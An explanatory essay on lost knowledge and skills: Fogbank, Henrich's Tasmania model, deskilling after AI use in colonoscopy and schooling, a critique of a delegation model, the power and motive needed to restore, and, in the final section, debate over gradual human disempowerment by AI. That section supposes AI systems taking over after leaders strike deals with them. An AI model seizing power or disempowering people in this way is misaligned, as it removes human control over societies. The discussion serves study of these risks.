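The United States lost and later regained the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material known by its code name and used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. Workers in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The original producers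 had kept few records, almost all the experts had retired or left, and the only production facility remaining was a small pilot plant.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) recognized early that it might struggle to remake Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving about two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA moved money for the pilot work to other programmes. It also dropped the idea of using a substitute that was easier to make, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

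In March 2007, the final batches turned out to have problems. NNSA launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which failed to fix them in time, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep a warhead assembly plant on standby. This was only about 2% of NNSA's 2008 estimate of $2.9 billion for the whole refurbishment, but the $69 million did not include building the new Fogbank plant.

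The technical cause was that the new Fogbank was purer than the old. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes a 2009 Los Alamos article, which explained that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The warhead needed the old level of impurity to work as intended, so NNSA had to change the process to make the product less pure.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that all NNSA had to do was give Fogbank some priority. GAO's findings partly support this, since the new plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. But priority alone would not have revealed in 2000 that the impurity mattered. The work also took about eight years, even though NNSA was better placed than most people who try to revive a lost process. It had some records, a pilot plant, old warheads that still contained the original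 material, and a customer that could not easily do without it.

### When a shrinking community loses its skills

A community can lose a skill even while its members are still practising it, unlike Fogbank's makers, who had stopped work and dispersed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), using the case of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. The about 4,000 people living there when Europeans arrived had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools, which became rarer and eventually disappeared.

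In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of $N$ people has some level of skill, and each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short. A learner's most likely result is lower than the expert's skill by an amount $\alpha$, which is larger for harder skills. Results vary by an amount $\beta$, so a few lucky or inventive learners become better than the person they copied. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, average skill changes in each generation by

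$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a constant of about 0.577. The term $-\alpha$ is the loss from imperfect copying. The term $\beta\varepsilon$ is a small correction, because the long upper tail makes the average result better than the most likely one. The term $\beta \ln N$ is how far the best of $N$ people is above the average, which grows with the size of the group because a large group is more likely to contain somebody exceptional.

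Average skill declines when the group is smaller than

$$N^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

The threshold is about 620 people if $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, about 1,670 if it is eight times, and about 4,550 if it is nine times. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the two easier skills but slowly lose the hardest one, even if everybody kept trying to learn it. The threshold applies to the number of people who can learn from one another, so being cut off from neighbours has the same effect as a fall in population.

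Some archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians lost anything they needed. People may have stopped making bone tools because the climate had warmed and they sewed fewer skins, or because getting other food became a better use of their time. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read (2006) attributed differences between hunter-gatherers' tools to their environment and way of life rather than to population size. Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood his model. The archaeological record can't easily settle the matter, because an abandoned tool looks much the same whether people forgot how to make it or no longer wanted it.

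The objection to the modelling is that learners may not copy the most skilled person. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) pointed out that people in small societies often learn from their parents. If each learner copied somebody at random, the $\ln N$ term would disappear and population size would not affect the average. Henrich and colleagues replied that children commonly start by learning from their parents but later turn to more skilled people.

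Evidence from outside Tasmania is mixed. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) found that larger island populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, but it compared only ten societies. Studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no such relationship. In a computer game run by Derex and colleagues (2013), larger groups were better at preserving the difficult skill of making a fishing net. The groups had only two to sixteen players, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that it explains what happened on an island over thousands of years.

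Henrich's model is a good reason to worry about a trade before its last practitioner dies, but it can't provide a safe minimum number of practitioners. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for organ building or cheese making, and a small change in their ratio changes the threshold a lot. Good manuals and quick feedback should also reduce $\alpha$, so a modern profession may survive with far fewer people than the model suggests for a craft learned only by watching.

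### Measuring what remains

Living practitioners are easy to count, but the total can be misleading if the work needs several specialities. If it needs ten, and each independently has an 80% chance of still having someone available, the chance of finding all ten is only about 11%. An assessor should therefore count each speciality separately, and include only people who can still do the work and are willing to teach it.

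Skills also fade in people who stop using them, and those people may not notice. When the United States suspended nuclear tests for three years from 1958, staff came to trust their computer models more, especially as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected their warheads. The time since people last did the work successfully is therefore better evidence of whether they still can than how confident they feel.

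One way to test whether a set of records is complete is to ask competent people from outside the original team to make the thing from them. This is a better test than the length of the records. The British scientists' manual clearly listed the parts of the bomb, but it would have failed this test because it lacked necessary information about crucibles.

Surviving examples help because people can compare their attempts with them. Suppose a process has five steps, each with ten plausible methods. If people can test only the finished product, they may have to try up to 100,000 combinations. If they can compare the result of every step with a surviving example, they need at most 50 trials. However, a finished object alone may not reveal how it was made. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill of making Stone Age flint tools, but they can't be sure that they strike the stone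 as the original makers did. This uncertainty matters only if the goal is to recover the original technique rather than to make sharp flints.

An assessor can roughly estimate the cost of relearning by trial and error. If each attempt costs 2 million and has a 10% chance of success, the expected cost is 20 million, but twenty attempts have about a 12% chance of all failing. The odds should improve as people learn from their mistakes, but may not if each failure is too expensive or dangerous to repeat, as with a forgotten surgical technique.

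### Lost or only expensive to revive

Knowledge is lost when nobody can describe or demonstrate a method that works, so reviving it means finding a method again. If somebody still can, reviving the knowledge may be expensive, but it takes only money, equipment and trainees. This is the case for a closed shipyard whose welders now work in the next town. Its owners can get a quotation for reopening it, and doubling the budget would probably speed up the work. When the knowledge is lost, any quotation is largely a guess, because nobody knows how many attempts will fail.

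It is easy to assume that a capability is only expensive to revive when some of the necessary knowledge is missing. NNSA budgeted for Fogbank as if the obstacle were mainly expense, when an essential part of the knowledge was missing. According to GAO, NNSA had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme against reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again". A small trial run is the cheapest way to find out whether the knowledge is still there, provided that people do it before they depend on the result.

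People may recover lost knowledge within a few years if trials are cheap, examples survive and somebody will pay. But if they delay, a loss that was only expensive to reverse can become practically irreversible. Suppose a trade has 40 experienced practitioners, a tenth of those remaining die or retire each year, and restarting it would take at least eight of them as teachers. The number of practitioners would fall below eight after a little over 15 years. A government that postponed the revival for 20 years, expecting to be richer by then, would find about five left.

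## Skills handed over to AI and whether they return

A profession can also lose a skill while all its members are still working, because a tool now does the task for them. This is usually called *deskilling*. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, defines it as the atrophy of a skill somebody once had. In principle, the remedy is simply for people to go back to doing the task themselves.

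Few researchers have tested whether people regain a skill by practising without AI. Many have shown that people who are used to AI do worse without it, which is evidence of a loss. To learn whether the loss is reversible, researchers have to withdraw the tool, let people practise without it, and then test them again.

### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations that find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of a doctor's skill. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

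Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did with the tool switched off, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

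AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors in busier clinics may have hurried. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

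After the tool arrived, the Polish doctors also still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had little opportunity to forget how. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. If that is right, they lost attention rather than knowledge, and attention is probably easier to regain.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

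| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. Their trial can't confirm this, because they didn't test anyone without AI during the middle phase. The doctors may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any.

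The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have mostly ignored it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they ignore. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors would normally have improved during the average of 17 months between their first and last phases, which could hide a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

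The trial is still the best available evidence on whether this skill returns, and it is mildly encouraging. But the doctors in it had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and their exposure to AI lasted only months. Doctors who use AI from their first day of training, or for twenty years, could fare worse.

### Students who learned with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. The experiment took place in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, another with GPT Tutor, which gave hints rather than answers, and a third without AI.

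During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers then took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without it. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

The 17% is a gap between two groups of students who were still learning. The GPT Base group may have learned less from their practice, so the gap doesn't show that they forgot anything. If they did learn less, they know less than they otherwise would have, though they may know more than when they started. Extra teaching might close the gap, but finding out would require a later test.

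Even a few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped more of them.

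That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group, so the sort of person who asks for answers may explain part of the difference.

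Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget fractions, so the participants more likely missed some practice, or got used to quick answers and made less effort. Both should be easy to reverse, but Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards.

Other recent experiments leave the same gap. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask AI for help. Participants improved on average. Unaided scores rose by 1.95 among people without AI and by 1.32 among those with cheap access to it, but the evidence that these gains differed was weak.

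*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes several more studies. The largest followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores, including on later entrance exams. Another, by Karny and colleagues, found no decline in skill after people had used AI. The Chinese study suggests that the harm can last while students keep using AI, but it doesn't show what happens when they stop.

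### A model in which lost skills do not return

With so little evidence on recovery, some researchers have turned to mathematical models. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict that human skill collapses once AI becomes good enough, and that the collapse is close to irreversible. Their model has three main quantities:

- $H$ is human capability, from 0 for no skill to 1 for full competence.
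- $D$ is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI, from 0 to 1.
- $K$ is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as $H$.

Human capability changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

The first term represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, $1-D$. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and the small number $\varepsilon$ allows people with no skill to start learning. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at a rate $\beta$ and increases with delegation.

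Delegation changes according to

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}$$

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly they respond. They also copy one another, where $\delta$ is the strength of that social pressure and $\bar{D}$ is the average level of delegation around them.

As long as $K$ is below 1, a society can end up either fully competent and delegating nothing ($H=1$, $D=0$) or without skill and delegating everything ($H=0$, $D=1$). Both states are stable, and the starting point determines which one the society reaches. When $K$ reaches 1, only full dependence remains stable. The model therefore has hysteresis, meaning that a dependent society doesn't recover just because the AI gets slightly worse.

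### How long recovery takes in the model

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They put the time scale for relearning at about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which is 2,000 time units when $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. They give this as the time needed for $H$ to rise from zero to 0.5 after all AI is gone.

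This is a mistake. The product $\alpha\varepsilon$ is the speed of learning only at the start, when people know nothing. Learning speeds up as soon as they know a little, and is about twice as fast by the time $H$ reaches 0.01. Even at the starting speed, $H$ would reach 0.5 after 1,000 units of time rather than 2,000.

With $D = 0$, the first equation has an exact solution. The time needed to climb from zero to a level $h$ is

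$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\left(\frac{h+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon(1-h)}\right)$$

This grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller roughly doubles the recovery time in the table below but makes the claimed time scale a hundred times longer.

| Learning rate $\alpha$ | Starting capacity $\varepsilon$ | Exact time to reach $H = 0.5$ | Claimed time scale $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ |
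|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 184 | 200,000 |
| 0.013 | 0.01 | 352 | 7,692 |

Park and colleagues' simulations agree with the exact solution. Recovery took 28.0 time units when $\varepsilon$ was 0.25 and 77.8 when it was 0.01, which is 2.8 times as long. The claimed time scale implies that it would take 25 times as long. A climb from 0.01 to 0.5 with $\alpha = 0.05$ would take almost exactly these times, so the simulations probably started slightly above zero.

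The claim about a decade of delegation also fails under the rates that Park and colleagues estimated from school test scores, $\alpha = 0.013$ and $\beta = 0.004$. If those rates are per year, ten years of total delegation would reduce capability by about 4%. Starting from $H = 0.64$, their estimate for the average rich country in 2003, people would need about eight years without AI to make up the loss.

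Recovery can still be very slow in the model if people learn slowly. The last row of the table uses the school learning rate, and if a unit is a year, nobody alive at the start would see capability return to half. A skill with a learning rate of 1 per year would return to half in less than five years. Park and colleagues had no data on how fast lost skills return, and they set the learning rate to 1 when they estimated forgetting rates for education, colonoscopy, navigation and flying.

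People may also never stop delegating. When skill is close to zero, it grows appreciably only if $\alpha(1-D)$ is greater than $\beta D$. With the model's standard rates of $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.03$, people would have to do more than 37.5% of the work themselves. But under the second equation, delegation rises towards 100% as long as the AI is better than they are. In this model, a society stays dependent because people keep using the AI, even though they could relearn the skill within a reasonable time if they stopped.

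That worry may be realistic, since people seldom give up a convenient tool. But the loss then depends on what people choose to do, and the model's assumptions about their choices are crude. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, yet people still learn to play because they enjoy it.

### Whether there is a threshold

In simulations of 100 people whose skills and habits varied at random, human skill collapsed when AI capability ($K$) passed about 0.85. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at $K = 0.85$, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95.

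The equations themselves contain no such threshold, because full competence remains stable until $K$ reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes some people into dependence early, but their choice of starting point may matter as much. Everyone in the simulations begins with a capability of about 0.8, so once $K$ exceeds 0.8 the AI is better than the average person from the first step. Even without randomness, the two equations with the standard rates lead from that starting point to full dependence at $K = 0.85$. A population that started close to full competence and delegated very little would keep its skill at the same value of $K$. Park and colleagues tested how the threshold changes with the learning rate, the forgetting rate, social pressure and the range of tasks AI can do, but not with the starting capability.

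Park and colleagues also compared AI with human experts on four sets of exam and coding questions. By that measure, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If the threshold were real and exam scores were a good measure of $K$, professions that rely heavily on AI should by now be losing their skills quickly. Only studies that follow the same workers over a long period could show whether this is happening. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, and say existing evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the sudden collapse.

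Even the forgetting rates are uncertain. In one study of airline pilots, 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness, and Park and colleagues treated this as a 38% loss of skill. But a small loss of skill in every pilot could have put many of them just below the pass mark. The rate for colonoscopy comes entirely from the Polish study, so it includes any part of the decline in that study that had other causes.

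Their main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model fits 102 scores from 15 countries closely ($R^2 = 0.946$), using internet adoption as its measure of delegation. This is weak support because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, the last year in the data, and having internet access does not mean that students delegate their mathematics work. The model also needs a starting level for each country, so much of the close fit may only reflect that countries with high scores in 2003 still had fairly high scores later.

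The average score fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. More than half of the decline came in the four years that included the pandemic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause from these data.

### Requiring people to practise without AI

One way to protect a skill is to make people use it. Park and colleagues simulated a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with $K$ set to 0.90.

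| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Requiring 20% practice, or one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than no requirement, as Park and colleagues emphasize, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full competence. Only the 40% rule raises capability above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. Random AI failures also preserved capability in the simulations, because they forced people to do the work themselves. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability was 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

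These percentages shouldn't be used to set policy, since they depend on the same untested assumptions as the threshold. Existing guidance gives the general idea some support. The US aviation regulator recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors should maintain their competence as well as acquire it.

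The Polish study suggests that a quota of unaided work may not be enough to preserve skills. The doctors worked without AI for almost half of their examinations, more than the strictest rule in the simulations required, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, the unaided work did not prevent it, perhaps because the doctors paid less attention on the days without AI. A hospital should therefore track how well its doctors perform without AI, and increase their practice or change its form if their results get worse.

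Practising without AI may also harm patients. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it in the same months. If a centre used AI on four days out of five instead of every day, doctors would miss adenomas in about six more patients per thousand. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, or by looking for polyps themselves before the AI shows its marks, but researchers would have to test whether these methods preserve skill as well as working without AI does.

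For students, the tool's design may matter more than how much time they spend without it. GPT Tutor was available throughout practice but gave hints, so students still had to work out the answers. Unlike a ban, this design lets students keep the help.

A profession also recovers a lost skill faster if it keeps a way to teach it. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which raise $\varepsilon$. In the table of recovery times, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.10 cuts the recovery time from 92 units to 45. Far fewer skills would have to be relearned from scratch if experienced people were still available to teach.

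### When a lost skill is a societal loss

People often give up skills without much harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and hardly anyone wants the skill back, because calculators are better and almost never fail. If a tool does everything people wanted from a skill, only those who valued the skill for itself have lost anything.

A society has more reason to worry about losing a skill if people still need it when the tool is unavailable, or to notice when the tool is wrong. Commenting on the Polish study, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that some would think the lost skill doesn't matter if doctors with AI find more cancer. Others, the expert said, would reply that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale without good supervision. The second argument is stronger when many hospitals use the same tool, because they would all miss the same kinds of growth.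 A doctor who can no longer find those growths unaided is unlikely to notice the pattern.

Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. A student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if she always has a calculator. But when Park and colleagues extended their model to two skills, they found that people could gain overall if AI took over one skill and they spent the time saved on the other. The benefit disappeared once AI became good at both.

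Whether a tool makes up for the lost skill also depends on the baseline. In the Polish centres, AI appeared to raise adenoma detection from 22.4% to 25.3% of examinations, but the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% before the centres had AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant, so AI may not have made patients worse off, but there is no sign that it helped them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate AI's benefits if the doctors in them have already become worse at working without it. A hospital can check for this only if it recorded its doctors' results before it started using the tool.

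## Loss of people with the power and motive to restore

A hospital that records its doctors' results may discover that they have lost a skill, but someone with the power and motive to restore it still has to decide to do so. Power means being able to restore what was lost, or make others do it, through money, legal authority or organization. Motive means wanting the restoration enough to put it ahead of other uses of that power. A person, group or institution with both is a restoring actor.

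To reverse a loss, a single actor, or a coalition whose members can bargain with one another, must have both the power and the motive to do so. Otherwise, the loss can be practically irreversible even if reversing it would be cheap, quick and technically easy. For example, a thousand former patients may badly want their rural hospital to reopen, and the health ministry may have the money, but the hospital will stay shut unless the patients can give the ministry a reason to reopen it.

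### How power and motive come apart

The people who want something back may scatter or die. When a fishing port closes, young families often leave first, and those who stay may be too few to win a council vote. But people can remain determined after they scatter. By 1973, Britain had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean to make way for an American military base. Fifty years later, they and their descendants were still campaigning to return, but governments that wanted the base held the power.

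People may come to depend on the change. If a city drains a marsh and builds 5,000 homes on it, the people who buy those homes will oppose restoring the marsh, even if they would once have opposed draining it.

Sometimes many potential restorers remain, but each waits for the others to act. Suppose restoring a river costs 10 million and would be worth 3 million to each of ten towns along it. No town gains by paying alone. Four towns could split the bill and each come out ahead, but every town would rather be one of the six that pay nothing. This problem is often easier to solve than the others, because a regional government that can tax all ten towns removes the reason to wait.

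A loss can also take away people's means of opposing it. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 introduced voting rules designed to exclude Black citizens. According to the historian C. Vann Woodward, the number of registered Black voters in the state fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Those who lost the vote could no longer help remove the politicians responsible. Effective federal protection came only with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, after decades of campaigning and with the support of politicians from other states. The United States could reverse the loss, but for most Black Louisianans who were adults in 1898, it lasted the rest of their lives.

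### Structural injustice and increasing returns

The philosopher Iris Marion Young describes how a whole economy can separate power from motive. In her account, a structural injustice exists when social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. Her main example is the global clothing industry, where brands and shoppers gain from the low pay of sweatshop workers.

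Pols and Romijn apply this idea to irreversible harm. The people who would gain most from changing an unjust system are unable to change it, while those who could change it have the strongest incentives to keep it as it is. The Tanzanian villagers who could not afford to dig out their swamp were in roughly this position.

The power and motive to restore can come together when a powerful institution takes up the interests of people without power, and institutions sometimes do this even against those who benefit from the loss. Pols and Romijn mention that the European Union limited how much of its transport fuel could come from food crops, although this shrank the market for companies that made such fuel. Part of the justification was that these fuels led to deforestation and higher food prices, which hurt poor rural communities most.

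Restoration may become harder the longer a new state of affairs lasts. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is prone to increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step more attractive than switching paths. Economists had already used the idea to explain why people stick with a technology once they have paid for it, learned to use it and seen everyone else use it. Pierson thought the effect was often stronger in politics, because a group that wins power can rewrite the rules in its own favour, institutions are often deliberately hard to change, and voters struggle to tell which policy caused which result.

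Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, so the next draw has an 80% chance of being red. Black has only about a 6% chance of ending up in the majority, even though red had no advantage at the start.

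Unlike the urn in the example, a society may contain people who are trying to restore what was lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of American railways, which had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard. Pierson also accepts that a path lasts only as long as the forces that maintain it. An assessor should therefore ask how powerful the beneficiaries of a loss are now and what keeps them in power.

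### Why Hebrew returned as an everyday language and Irish has not

Language revivals are a good test of this criterion because some had committed people but few other advantages, and others had the reverse. Hebrew had no community of native speakers for well over a thousand years, but many Jews could still read it because it survived in prayer, scholarship and letters, and by the nineteenth century also in newspapers and novels.

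Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist who settled in Jerusalem in 1881, raised his first son to speak only Hebrew. One family could not revive a language, but teachers in the new Jewish farming settlements began to teach other subjects in Hebrew. Hebrew was a national cause, and it was also useful every day as a common language for immigrants who spoke Yiddish, Russian, Arabic and other languages. The immigrants also ran their own schools and could choose the language of teaching. A census during the First World War found that roughly 40% of Jews in Palestine used Hebrew as their main language.

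Written sources and committed people partly made up for the lack of native Hebrew speakers. The revivalists had to invent words for modern things and settle on a pronunciation, and modern Hebrew carries many traces of the languages they already spoke. They made Hebrew a language of daily life again but could not recover the way it was spoken in ancient Judea.

Irish remains little used in daily life despite a century of state support. When most of Ireland became self-governing in 1922, it still had hundreds of thousands of Irish speakers, many of them native. The new government made Irish the national language, required schools to teach it and favoured Irish speakers for public jobs. In the 2022 census, about 1.87 million people said they could speak Irish, but fewer than 72,000 said they spoke it daily outside education.

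Most Irish people already shared English and needed it to find work in the cities or abroad, so even those who sincerely supported the revival could have little reason to speak Irish at home. The government had power and a motive, but it couldn't make parents raise their children in Irish, and too few parents had a strong enough motive of their own. A revival may therefore need many people with the power and motive to restore what was lost, not just one government.

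Other differences between the two cases complicate the comparison. Hebrew benefited from mass migration into a new society, which few language movements can arrange, while poverty and emigration had been weakening Irish for generations. The Irish revival also succeeded by a looser standard, since far more people can speak some Irish now than in 1922.

An assessor has to judge motive by what people were doing before the outcome was known. Otherwise the criterion could explain failures only in hindsight, because it is always possible to say that people didn't want something enough. In 1922, an assessor could have seen that most Irish parents were raising their children in English, and that many Jewish settlers in Palestine were already sending theirs to Hebrew schools.

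### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could take away people's influence over their own societies, and with it their ability to get that influence back. They call this gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't require machines, or anyone using them, to seize power suddenly. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
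2. AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people reduces that need.
3. Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI, even when their leaders have doubts.
4. People's losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour AI.
5. The people who lose influence thereby lose the leverage they would need to reverse the change.

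If every step holds, the loss would be both worldwide and permanent.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, after tracking countries over long periods, that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Being needed is probably one of several sources of people's influence, so no longer being needed would weaken them but not necessarily leave them powerless.

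*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another way people could lose the power to reverse a loss, in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In this scenario, institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, so they cannot challenge the AI's decisions, and their disempowerment becomes irreversible.

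The last step in this chain needs more support. People who have lost a skill may be able to relearn it, and they can object to a decision without being able to make a better one. For example, a patient can sue a hospital without knowing how to perform surgery. Lost skill makes disempowerment irreversible only if nobody with the power to stop the delegation wants to stop it.

### Whether everybody would lose power

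*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique to which several of the original paper's co-authors replied, argues that most people might lose power but that everybody is unlikely to. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own shares, land and machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If the systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the systems' running costs, and governments could tax any surplus. Wealth would probably become extremely concentrated among a few people.

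Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that people may have little say over income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend the money it collects. Another reply was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

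The critic answered that people already depend completely on the state to protect what they own. That is true, but today they can strike if the state stops protecting them, which they could not do if nobody needed their work.

The monarchy is a weaker example than it looks. As one commenter noted, English kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another was deposed. Later monarchs gave up most of their remaining power without a fight, but they knew what had happened to those two kings.

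The critic also asks how presidents and company heads could lose control if AI reliably did what they wanted, since they would be few, could get honest advice from AI, and would have good reason to cooperate to avoid a shared disaster. The critic guesses that total human disempowerment under these conditions is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. A co-author replied that leaders might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over, and that their rivals might then have to accept similar deals to keep up.

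The critic has the stronger case on whether everybody would lose power, because nobody has explained in much detail how the most powerful people would lose theirs. But everyone else's loss could still be practically irreversible if a few thousand owners kept control, because those owners could restore other people's influence only by giving up some of their own. Most people would then have a motive to change the system but no power to do so, as Young describes.

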